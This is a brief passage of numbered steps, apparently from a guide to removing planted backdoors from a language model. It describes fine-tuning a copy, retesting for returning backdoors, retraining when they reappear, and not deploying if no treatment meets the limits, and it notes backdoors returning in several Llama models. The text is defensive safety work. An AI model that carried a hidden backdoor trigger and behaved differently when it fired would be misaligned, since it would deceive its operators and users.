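11. Fine-tune a copy of the result on ordinary data and repeat all the tests. Experiments support this, because backdoors returned in several Llama models. If the planted backdoors come back, change the training answers or the learning rate and start again from the suspect model.
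12. If no treatment meets all the limits, don't deploy the model. The limits themselves are a judgement about acceptable risk, which no experiment can settle.
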